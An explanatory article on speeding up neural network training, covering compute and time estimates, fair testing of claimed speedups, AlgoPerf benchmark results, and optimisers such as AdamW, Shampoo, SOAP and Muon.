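# Algorithmic speedups in neural network training, and whether they can combine into a tenfold cut in training time

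## What determines how long training takes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training sets those values from data. Training a large network is slow and expensive, and researchers have proposed many ways to speed it up. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) classified more than 200 papers on the subject. Some proposals change the training procedure, for example the rule that adjusts the values or the data that the network sees. Others keep the procedure the same and run it faster on the same chips, or spread it over more of them. Most single changes save a modest amount of time. It is harder to tell whether enough of them could combine into a tenfold cut, and the first step is to work out where the time goes.

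### The training loop

The adjustable values are the network's weights, or parameters. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For a language model, it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27 for the right token.

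Training repeats a short cycle, which Bartoldson and colleagues describe roughly like this:

1. The program loads a batch, a small subset of the training data, and moves it to the chip.
2. In the forward pass the batch goes through the network layer by layer and yields predictions and a loss. The chip keeps many of the intermediate results in memory, because the backward pass needs them.
3. In the backward pass the chip works back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. The result is the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
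4. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, updates every weight.

The simplest optimiser subtracts a multiple of the gradient $g$ from the weights $w$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The loss falls slowly if $\eta$ is too small, and can fluctuate or diverge if it is too large. Most current optimisers also use information from earlier gradients to adjust the step.

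One trip around the cycle is a step. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, though language models often see most of their text only once, so people in the field usually count tokens instead. The total time is the sum of the times of all the steps, and if the steps take about equally long this becomes

$$\text{training time} = \text{steps} \times \text{seconds per step}$$

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block that moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron that processes each token on its own. Most of the arithmetic in both parts is multiplication of large matrices, so the total is easy to estimate.

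### From arithmetic to minutes

Training compute, written $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations that a run uses. (The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation.) For a transformer with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 operations per weight per token come from the matrix multiplications, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows. The forward pass takes 2, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes 4, because each matrix needs two matrix multiplications of the same size as the one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient passed to the previous layer.

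The formula is approximate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early source for it, leaves the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) out of $N$, while other counts include them or include only the output projection. The choice matters for small models. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, $N$ should be the number of active parameters rather than the total. The formula also ignores the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. *How To Scale Your Model* puts that part at about $T/(8d)$ of the rest, for a text of $T$ tokens and a model of width $d$, so it takes as much compute as the rest only when $T$ reaches about $8d$.

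Dividing the operations by the rate at which the hardware performs them gives the time:

$$\text{training time} = \frac{C}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

*Transformer Math*, a guide from the open-source research group EleutherAI, gives the same relation as $C \approx \tau T$, where $\tau$ is the rate that the whole set of chips achieves. No real run reaches the theoretical peak that manufacturers advertise. Hardware utilisation is the share of that peak that training achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as tokens per second times operations per token, divided by the peak rate.

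As an example, take the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters. Training it on 10 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times (1.24 \times 10^{8}) \times 10^{10} \approx 7.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations.}$$

NVIDIA's A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). Eight A100s at an assumed utilisation of 50% perform about $1.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, so the run should take about 99 minutes.

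That is close to what happens. Willison (2024) links to a run in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained this model on this number of tokens with eight A100s. It took 90 minutes and cost $20. That time implies a utilisation of about 55%, or nearer 64% if the operation count includes the attention term, which adds some 15% for a model this small. Utilisation can be much lower in large modern runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady-state pretraining on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, and at that utilisation the example run would take almost four hours.

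The first formula gives the same 99 minutes. Mintlify's *Reproducing GPT-2* sets the batch for this model at about half a million tokens, so 10 billion tokens take about 20,000 steps of 0.3 seconds each. Batch size links the two formulas, because the number of tokens equals batch size times steps. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) accordingly writes $6ND$ as $6NBS$, where $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch and $S$ is the number of steps.

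### Where a saving can come from

Bartoldson and colleagues divide algorithmic speedups into those that reduce the number of training steps and those that shorten each step. A step takes less time if it contains less arithmetic, if each chip does the arithmetic faster, or if more chips share it. Together with reducing the number of steps, these make four kinds of improvement, which differ in how they affect training compute and chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they run).

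| What changes | Typical means | Training compute | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps, same batch | Better optimiser, starting weights or data | Falls | Fall |
| Fewer operations per step | Smaller model, or one that uses fewer weights per token | Falls | Fall, if the chips stay as busy |
| More operations per second on each chip | Better low-level code, lower-precision arithmetic | Same | Fall |
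| More chips | Splitting each batch or the model across them | Same | Same at best |

In the example, $D$ was fixed at 10 billion tokens. When training instead runs until the model reaches a target loss, $D$ can vary, and a better optimiser saves compute because the model reaches that loss after fewer tokens.

A change in one row often affects another. Suppose a new optimiser needs 30% fewer steps but makes each step 20% longer. Training then takes $0.7 \times 1.2 = 0.84$ of the original time, a speedup of 1.19× rather than the 1.43× expected from the step count alone. People more often overlook this kind of interaction when they change the batch size. Doubling the batch can at best halve the number of steps, and it doubles the arithmetic in each one. Even then, the total compute stays the same, so training is faster only if extra chips or idle capacity on the existing ones can take up the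 work. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, the number of steps hardly falls and most of the extra arithmetic is wasted.

Reducing the number of operations doesn't guarantee shorter training. Bartoldson and colleagues timed variants of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on an A100 GPU. Replacing its layers with products of smaller matrices cut the operation count considerably but made the network slower, because the chip spent longer moving data and launching many small jobs. Removing the normalisation operations, which are a negligible share of the arithmetic, cut the time significantly. The time per FLOP varied by a factor of ten across individual operations.

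### Speedup and compute-equivalent gain

A recipe is the full set of choices that define a training run, and a baseline is the recipe that serves for comparison. The speedup of a new recipe is the baseline's time divided by the new time to the same target:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

A speedup of 2× means training reaches the same target in half the time. The target has to stay the same because anyone can finish sooner by accepting a worse model. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore pair each speedup with the relative change in model quality, and call a recipe strictly better only if it is faster and the quality has not dropped.

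Compute-equivalent gain is the corresponding measure for operations. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits the idea to Davidson and colleagues. In the plainest version, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes the gain a function of scale. If the old recipe reaches some performance with compute $C$, the new one reaches it with $C/f(C)$, where $f(C)$ is the gain at that amount of compute. For many changes $f$ is roughly constant, but for some it varies, so a gain is hard to interpret without the scale at which it was measured. In the paper's experiments, for example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of language model, more than tripled between an easier and a harder target loss.

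Training time falls in proportion to the operation count when the number of chips, their peak rate and their utilisation stay the same. The two diverge when a change makes the arithmetic faster without reducing it, or reduces it in a way that leaves the chips idle. How much this matters depends on the starting point. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size to a loss of 3.28 on eight NVIDIA H100 chips in as little time as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach and colleagues, finds that operation count and training time fell almost together in the contest, with only about 1.1× of the total improvement coming from anything else. The 1.1× is rough because language models estimated the operation counts. The contest also began from highly optimised code, which left little room for improvements other than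 reducing the operation count.

### Shorter is not the same as cheaper

The cost of training on rented hardware is the number of chips times the hours times the hourly price per chip. Time and cost therefore rise and fall together if the number of chips is fixed, but not necessarily if it can change.

In version 3.0 of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that times training to a set quality, NVIDIA needed 64.3 minutes on 512 GPUs for a language model with 175 billion parameters, and 44.8 minutes on 768 GPUs of the same system. The time fell by 30%, but the GPU-minutes rose from about 32,900 to 34,400, so at a constant price per GPU-minute the faster run costs 4 or 5% more. This is a good result, because splitting work across chips usually loses some efficiency to communication.

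A reported speedup can also combine added hardware with more efficient training. In a later round, NVIDIA reported a run 2.7× faster than its previous best on the same type of chip, but the new run used more than twice as many GPUs, along with lower-precision arithmetic. Total GPU-minutes therefore fell by at most about a quarter.

Training can also become cheaper while taking the same time or much longer. EleutherAI gives the extreme case, in which using 1,000 GPUs for an hour costs the same as using one GPU for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A small discount on the single GPU would make the longer run cheaper. Over longer periods, time and cost usually both fall, but by different factors. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), the largest GPT-2 originally took 168 hours and about $43,000 to train, while a 2026 run that beat its benchmark score took 3.04 hours and about $73.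 The later run took 55 times less time and roughly 600 times less money, and cheaper computation accounts for a good part of the difference.

### What a tenfold cut requires

If speedups multiply, the arithmetic of a tenfold cut is simple. One change of 10× would do it. So would three changes of about 2.15× each, since $2.15^3 \approx 10$, or about 24 changes of 10% each, since $1.1^{24} \approx 9.8$. (A 10% speedup means 1.1×, which takes 9% off the time. With changes that each take a full 10% off, 22 are enough.)

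Some terms in the formula can be improved more than others. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 50% in the example run would give at most a twofold speedup, and in practice less. A tenfold speedup on the same eight chips would therefore need at least a further factor of 5 from using fewer operations or faster, lower-precision ones. Buying ten times as many chips might shorten the run considerably, but it would not reduce the cost.

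Small gains can multiply to more than a tenfold speedup. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 successive records in the speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31, or between 4 and 5% per record. Each record was measured with the earlier changes already in place, so the successive ratios multiply to give the total speedup. Most published speedups come from separate experiments with separate baselines, and they won't necessarily multiply in this way. Twenty-four improvements of 10% make a tenfold cut only if each still delivers its 10% when combined with the other 23. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of changes, they measured a compute-equivalent gain of 7.9×, whereas the product of the individual gains was 21.7×.

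## Testing a claimed speedup

A speedup is measured relative to a baseline, so a slow baseline makes it larger. Suppose a recipe uses half the learning rate it should. A new optimiser that takes larger steps will reach the target much sooner, but so would the old optimiser with its learning rate doubled. A poor baseline can also make published gains overlap. Two methods that compensate for the same fault may each show a 1.5× speedup, but using both won't give 2.25×, because the fault only needs correcting once.

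### Six steps of a fair test

Most errors in a speedup claim are visible in the loss curves, which plot the loss on held-out data during training.

1. Fix the target, the hardware and the data. Otherwise an easier target or a faster chip can pass for a better method. The warning signs are curves that end at different losses, or a target so easy that the curves cross it while they are still falling fast and may yet change order. If the machines differ, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, suggest measuring the seconds per step on one reference machine and multiplying by the number of steps. Speedruns settle the matter by rule.

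2. Tune the baseline with the same budget as the new method. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. If the authors of a method try 50 settings for it and copy the baseline's from an old paper, part of the gap comes from tuning. Such a gap often opens early in training, and it shrinks when someone changes the baseline's learning rate.

3. Run to the end of the learning-rate schedule. Most recipes lower the learning rate towards zero over the run, and models tend to reach their best performance only when it gets there. Kaddour and colleagues describe a common mistake. Two methods train for the same number of steps, the new one finishes sooner because its steps are cheaper, and the authors compare the models at that moment. The baseline's learning rate is then still high. Its curve is well above the other one at that point, but falls steeply afterwards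 and often ends at about the same loss. The remedy is to shorten the baseline's schedule so that both finish together.

4. Repeat with several random seeds. The seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A single run can be lucky, and anyone who tries enough seeds can find a lucky one. Curves from different seeds form a band, and if the bands of two methods overlap at the target, the difference may be noise. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a speedrun track in which results must clear a statistical threshold for this reason.

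5. Report wall-clock time as well as steps, since longer steps can cancel out a saving in their number. Plotting the same runs against seconds shows this at once, because the gap narrows or reverses. The overhead can be large: one method of selecting training examples took about 5.3 times as long as ordinary training for the same number of steps when Kaddour and colleagues tested it.

6. Repeat at several model sizes. One pair of curves can't show whether a gain depends on scale. With three or four sizes, a gain that exists only in small models shows up as a gap that narrows from each size to the next. If a speedup falls from 1.4× to 1.2× to 1.1× as the model grows, there is little reason to expect much from it in a model larger still.

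### An invented example

Suppose a paper claims a 2× speedup for a new optimiser, reporting that it trains a small language model to the target loss in 10,000 steps, where the baseline needs 20,000. The new optimiser was tuned over 30 settings, but the baseline's learning rate came from a recipe for a different model.

Someone then repeats the comparison and gives the baseline 30 trials as well. With a better learning rate and a shorter schedule, the baseline reaches the target in 13,000 steps. They also measure 0.300 seconds per step for the baseline and 0.354 for the new optimiser, which is slower because it does extra matrix arithmetic.

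| Comparison (invented numbers) | Baseline | New optimiser | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, untuned baseline | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2.00× |
| Steps, tuned baseline | 13,000 | 10,000 | 1.30× |
| Time, tuned baseline | 65 min | 59 min | 1.10× |

Tuning the baseline accounts for most of the drop, a factor of 1.54 compared with 1.18 for the overhead. The remaining saving is 6 minutes. If finishing times vary by 3 or 4 minutes between seeds, one run of each method isn't enough to establish that saving.

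The original claim holds for someone who still uses the untuned recipe, since switching optimisers would cut their training time from 100 minutes to 59. But changing only the learning rate and schedule would cut it to 65.

### Fixed time budgets in *No Train No Gain*

In 2023 Kaddour and colleagues tested six methods whose authors had reported faster training:

- Layer stacking trains a shallow network first and then doubles its depth by copying its layers.
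- Layer dropping skips randomly chosen layers at each step.
- Selective backprop runs the backward pass mainly on examples with a high loss.
- RHO loss, the method with the 5.3-fold overhead, prefers examples on which the model does much worse than a small reference model.
- Lion and Sophia are optimisers. Sophia's authors had claimed a 2× speedup over AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, in steps, compute and time.

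The original papers on four of the six (layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and Sophia) contained the learning-rate error of step 3.

The test used two older language models, T5-Base and a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, though the two data-selection methods ran only on BERT. Each model trained for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single GPU, and the learning rate decayed fully within each budget. Kaddour and colleagues tuned every method's hyperparameters and measured the trained models' performance on language tasks. With 24 hours of training, none of the six methods improved on the baseline. Layer stacking came closest, averaging 79.4 against the baseline's 78.3 on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. That difference is about as large as the variation in the baseline's results between seeds.

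Layer stacking did help in shorter runs. On a test of following instructions, the T5 model with layer stacking scored 38.9 after 6 hours. The baseline scored 34.2 after 6 hours and 38.3 after 12, so layer stacking reached a score of about 38 roughly twice as fast. After 24 hours, the model with layer stacking still scored 38.9, while the baseline had reached 39.5, so the early speedup did not last through a full day of training.

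Overhead only partly explains the disappointing results. Kaddour and colleagues also ran the data-selection methods for 12 hours without counting the time spent on selection. RHO loss reached a slightly lower validation loss than the baseline (2.19 against 2.21) but did worse on GLUE, and selective backprop did not improve on the baseline's loss. Sophia showed no speedup on BERT even when they excluded the time for its extra calculations.

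The tests used small models and short runs, and the two new optimisers were hard to fit into the existing recipes. Both produced numerical errors on BERT in the default number format. Even in a more stable format, Lion averaged 62.0 on GLUE after 6 hours, with a spread of 13.7 across three seeds. The results are strong evidence that the claimed speedups don't automatically carry over to a new setting, but weaker evidence that they were absent in the original one.

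### AlgoPerf

When a method fails someone else's test, its developers can always reply that the tester tuned it badly. In AlgoPerf, a benchmark from a working group at MLCommons (the organisation that also runs MLPerf), developers submit a complete training algorithm with its tuning instructions, and the organisers run it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, attributes a stall in progress to the lack of a convincing standard for comparison.

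The first competition had eight workloads, each a fixed combination of dataset, model, loss function, validation target and time limit. Entrants could change the update rule, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and how batches were built, but not the model. Every run used a machine with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The organisers computed all the results, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. An entry that missed a target within the time limit received an infinite time for that workload.

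The score combines speed with reliability. If $t_{s,w}$ is the time that entry $s$ needs on workload $w$, its performance profile is the share of the $W$ workloads on which it comes within a factor $\tau$ of the fastest entry:

$$\rho_s(\tau) = \frac{1}{W}\left|\left\{w : t_{s,w} \le \tau \min_{s'} t_{s',w}\right\}\right|$$

The score is the average height of this profile between $\tau = 1$ and an upper limit, which was 4 in the competition. An entry that is fastest on every workload scores 1.

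There were two sets of rules for tuning. Under external tuning, the entrant supplied one list of five settings, or one range to draw them from, for all the workloads. The organisers ran five trials on each workload and counted only the fastest. They repeated this with new seeds until they had five results, then took the median. This imitated a lab that can try several settings in parallel. Under self-tuning, each run had only one trial and any tuning counted towards the time, so the time limit was three times as long.

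### Results of the first competition

The competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 4,000 runs. Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, taking on average 27.87% less training time than the baseline, NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. That is a speedup of 1.39×. Adam and its relatives scale each weight's update separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how the gradients of different weights relate.

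Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the planned decay of the learning rate with an average over earlier weights, won under the self-tuning rules. It was the only self-tuning entry to beat the baseline for those rules, taking 7.76% less time (a 1.08× speedup). It also took about 10% less time than the externally tuned baseline on the seven workloads that both could train, with one trial instead of the baseline's five.

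Distributed Shampoo's average hides a wide range. The middle columns give the share of the time limit that each method used.

| Workload | Time limit | Baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising clicks | 2.1 h | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.45× |
| MRI reconstruction | 2.5 h | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.53× |
| Images, ResNet-50 | 17.5 h | missed | missed | – |
| Images, vision transformer | 21.5 h | 0.91 | 0.43 | 2.12× |
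| Speech, Conformer | 17.0 h | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.15× |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 15.4 h | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1.05× |
| Molecular properties | 5.1 h | 0.42 | 0.18 | 2.33× |
| Translation | 13.4 h | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.08× |

A paper that tested only molecules could have honestly claimed a 2.3× speedup, while one that tested only DeepSpeech would have found almost none. The average also counts a missed target as one reached just after the time limit, so ResNet-50 counts as no difference. Without ResNet-50, the average speedup calculated from the table is about 1.46×.

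This treatment of missed targets makes average speedup a poor guide to which method to use. An entry called CASPR Adaptive had a valid time on only four of the eight workloads. It ranked third by average speedup, at 24.33%, but eighth by benchmark score. The winners did well mostly by reaching targets reliably. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two workloads, and five entries were fastest on at least one.

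Kasimbeg and colleagues also checked whether the entries worked only on the workloads known in advance. The organisers held back six variants, with changes such as a different activation function or normalisation layer, and an entry that failed on a variant lost its score on the original workload. The top entries did well on the variants, and ignoring the variants in the scoring made only two entries swap places, though entrants knew there would be variants, which may have discouraged overfitting. Removing a single workload from the scoring changed a winner in only one case. The competition trained each workload at one size, so it didn't test whether the speedups hold for larger models.

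### Engineering a fair comparison

Entrants could write their algorithms in JAX or PyTorch, the two main software frameworks for neural networks, so the organisers had to build every workload twice and make the versions equivalent. The frameworks differ in small ways that affect training, such as how they draw starting weights by default and which formula they use for a common activation function. Speed was harder to match. The advertising workload at first took 68% longer in PyTorch than in JAX, but after software upgrades and other fixes it took 10% less time.

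Most of the remaining gaps were within 12%, but that bound is larger than the 8% by which Schedule-Free AdamW, a PyTorch entry, beat the self-tuning baseline, which ran in JAX. The gaps went in both directions and partly cancelled across the workloads, so they probably don't explain the win. Still, 8% is close to the smallest lead such a comparison can detect.

### The 2026 leaderboard

The updated benchmark runs on four A100 GPUs and has a ninth workload, pretraining a language model on web text. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 self-tuning entries. A new version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.568, but it reached the target on only six of the nine workloads. It missed the target on language modelling, though a JAX version of the same algorithm reached it. On the four workloads where both the winner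 and the older NAdamW baseline reached the target, the published times give an average speedup of about 1.10×, though the winner was slower on one.

The second-place entry is the benchmark's best evidence for the strength of a good baseline. It used AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term average of past gradients to AdamW. This average was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads were planned to last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so it had almost no effect. The entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW, and it beat 11 of the other 12 entries. A version in which the long-term average did take effect came twelfth overall, although it was faster on the language-modelling workload (27% of the time limit against 38%).

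Lion, one of the optimisers from *No Train No Gain*, came eleventh. It reached four of the nine targets and used 48% of the time limit on language modelling, so it was again slower than AdamW. AlgoPerf can't test layer stacking or layer dropping because entrants may not change the model. The rules allow data selection, but no entrant made significant use of it in the first competition.

The 2026 results also show how much a ranking depends on the target and the tuning. Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole matrices of weights, came sixth, but it would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier. According to Kasimbeg and colleagues, a large study of pretraining optimisers by Wen and colleagues similarly found that Muon does best in shorter runs. A second Muon entry, with different settings and slower code, came tenth, and the settings accounted for most of the difference between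 the two scores.

To directly measure the effect of tuning, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings each for Muon and NAdamW on all nine workloads. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time the run took to reach the target, and estimated that time for runs that fell short. Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51 with the best settings for each workload, but 0.93 and 0.99 with one setting for all nine.

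## Choosing the optimiser

The optimiser is a natural first thing to change, because replacing it doesn't require changing the model or the data. Optimisers also have some of the largest claimed speedups. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimisers whose developers claimed speedups over AdamW, including eight who claimed 2×. In the paper's own comparison, no optimiser was more than 1.4× faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

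### From gradient descent to AdamW

Plain gradient descent uses only the current batch's gradient, which is a noisy estimate. Momentum replaces it with a running average:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + (1-\mu)\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m$$

With $\mu = 0.9$, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Components that keep the same sign add up, and those that keep changing sign mostly cancel.

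Momentum still uses one learning rate for every weight. Gradients in a transformer differ greatly in size, and a rate that is safe for the weights with the largest gradients barely moves the others. Adam therefore keeps a second running average, of the squared gradients, and uses it to scale each weight's step separately. At step $t$ it computes

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

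$$\hat m = \frac{m}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

The divisions in the second line correct for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so every weight moves by almost exactly $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. Later, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign still moves by about $\eta$ per step, while a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves much less.

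AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Older implementations added the weight decay term to the gradient, so Adam's scaling distorted it. AdamW applies the decay directly to the weights. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the decay coefficient, and much of the disagreement about newer optimisers depends on that product.

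### Treating a weight matrix as a matrix

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers, but a layer multiplies its input by the whole matrix. The singular value decomposition describes what this multiplication does. It writes any matrix as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each pair. If a few singular values of a gradient are much larger than the rest, the update changes the layer mostly along the corresponding directions.

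Shampoo corrects for this with two running averages, one for the rows of the gradient and one for the columns:

$$L \leftarrow \beta L + (1-\beta)\,GG^\top, \qquad R \leftarrow \beta R + (1-\beta)\,G^\top G, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}$$

The inverse roots shrink the update along directions in which gradients have been large and enlarge it along those in which they have been small, much as Adam does for single weights. Khona, Vavre and colleagues show in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) that without the averaging, the result is exactly $UV^\top$, with every singular value set to 1.

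SOAP keeps Shampoo's two averages but uses them differently. It computes their eigenvectors $Q_L$ and $Q_R$, rotates the gradient into those directions, runs Adam there and rotates the result back:

$$\Delta W = Q_L\,\mathrm{Adam}(Q_L^\top G\, Q_R)\,Q_R^\top$$

If the two rotations do nothing, SOAP is the same as Adam.

Muon does without $L$ and $R$. It keeps a running average $M$ of the gradients and applies the $UV^\top$ result to that average directly, a step known as orthogonalisation:

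$$M \leftarrow \mu M + (1-\mu)\,G, \qquad W \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\, s\,\mathrm{Orth}(M)$$

The factor $s$ depends on the shape of the matrix. Muon updates only the matrices in the hidden layers, and AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output layer and the one-dimensional parameters.

### Orthogonalisation by Newton-Schulz

Computing a full singular value decomposition for every matrix at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. It first divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Then it repeats

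$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each repetition leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and changes every singular value $s$ to $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. The simplest choice is $a = 3/2$, $b = -1/2$, $c = 0$. A singular value of 1 then stays at 1, and a small one grows by about 50% with each repetition.

Take this lopsided average gradient:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

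Its singular values are 9, for inputs whose two components are equal, and 1, for inputs whose components are opposite. Newton-Schulz with the simple coefficients gives:

| Repetitions | Diagonal entries | Other entries | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (after scaling) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
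| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ratio between the two directions has gone from 9:1 to 1:1. Adam's first step on the same matrix would set all four entries to 1, because all four gradients are positive. The singular values of that matrix are 2 and 0, so Adam would remove the weaker direction altogether. (This is a deliberately awkward case, and Adam's later steps depend on the history of each entry.)

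In practice, Muon usually makes five repetitions with coefficients that raise small singular values faster but leave them near 1 rather than exactly at 1. Very small values may still not get close to 1. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) measured the singular values of the scaled average in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that they decrease as models grow. The decrease is mild up to the middle and later-middle layers, where the usual settings should stay accurate at much larger sizes, but the paper recommends separate settings for each layer in frontier models. Muon's advantage could therefore shrink as models grow, but the effect is probably minor, since Khona and colleagues found only a slightly lower loss when they computed the orthogonalisation exactly.

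### Extra memory and time

| Optimiser | Stored numbers per weight, square matrix | Main extra work per step |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 | Almost none |
| AdamW | 2 | Almost none |
| Muon | 1 | Repeated matrix products |
| Shampoo with momentum | 3 or more | Inverse roots of $L$ and $R$ |
| SOAP | 6 | Updating eigenvectors, rotating the gradient |

SOAP uses more memory per weight for matrices that are not square. If one side is four times as long as the other, it stores 10.5 numbers per weight, unless it splits the matrix into smaller blocks.

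Muon's extra arithmetic is easy to estimate. For an $n \times n$ matrix, one repetition has three matrix products of $2n^3$ operations each, so five repetitions take $30n^3$. The forward and backward passes take $6n^2B$ for a batch of $B$ tokens. The overhead is therefore

$$\frac{30n^3}{6n^2B} = \frac{5n}{B}$$

Training a model of width 1,024 takes about 1% more arithmetic with batches of 500,000 tokens, and would take 32% more with batches of 16,000.

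Measured overheads depend heavily on the code. In *Muon*, the optimiser's developers, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), put the extra wall-clock time at less than 3%, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced the overhead of matrix-based optimisers to below 10%. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, timed many optimisers on a single GPU and found that SOAP slows down the most as models grow towards a billion parameters. Large runs split matrices across many chips. AdamW can update any fragment on its own, but Muon and SOAP need the whole matrix in one place or extra communication. Khona and colleagues assign complete layers to each GPU for the update and send out the results during the next forward pass.

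Without a fast implementation, Muon's overhead per step can cancel out the time saved by needing fewer steps. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on image-generation models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after an equal number of steps at all four sizes, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less wall-clock time.

### The 2025 comparison of eleven optimisers

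Wen and colleagues used eleven optimisers, including AdamW, to train language models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, which an earlier study had found to make the best use of a fixed compute budget.

Most of the effort went into tuning. For six of the smaller settings, the researchers varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated until nothing helped. For six more settings, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best value changed with scale. They then fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose the hyperparameters for the 1.2-billion-parameter runs. For AdamW they also ran a full sweep at that size, and the formula's values came within 0.003 of the best loss.

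To turn losses into speedups, they fitted a curve of AdamW's final loss against training tokens for each model size. If another optimiser used 10 billion tokens to reach a loss that AdamW would need 13 billion to reach, its speedup was 1.3×. This measure counts only tokens, so it leaves out any extra time the optimiser takes per step.

The most useful result for shortening a run was that common baselines are poorly tuned. Many optimiser papers compare against AdamW with GPT-3's settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to 2× faster on a model of about 100 million parameters. In Wen and colleagues' sweep for a model of similar size, the best value was 0.008, about 13 times as high.

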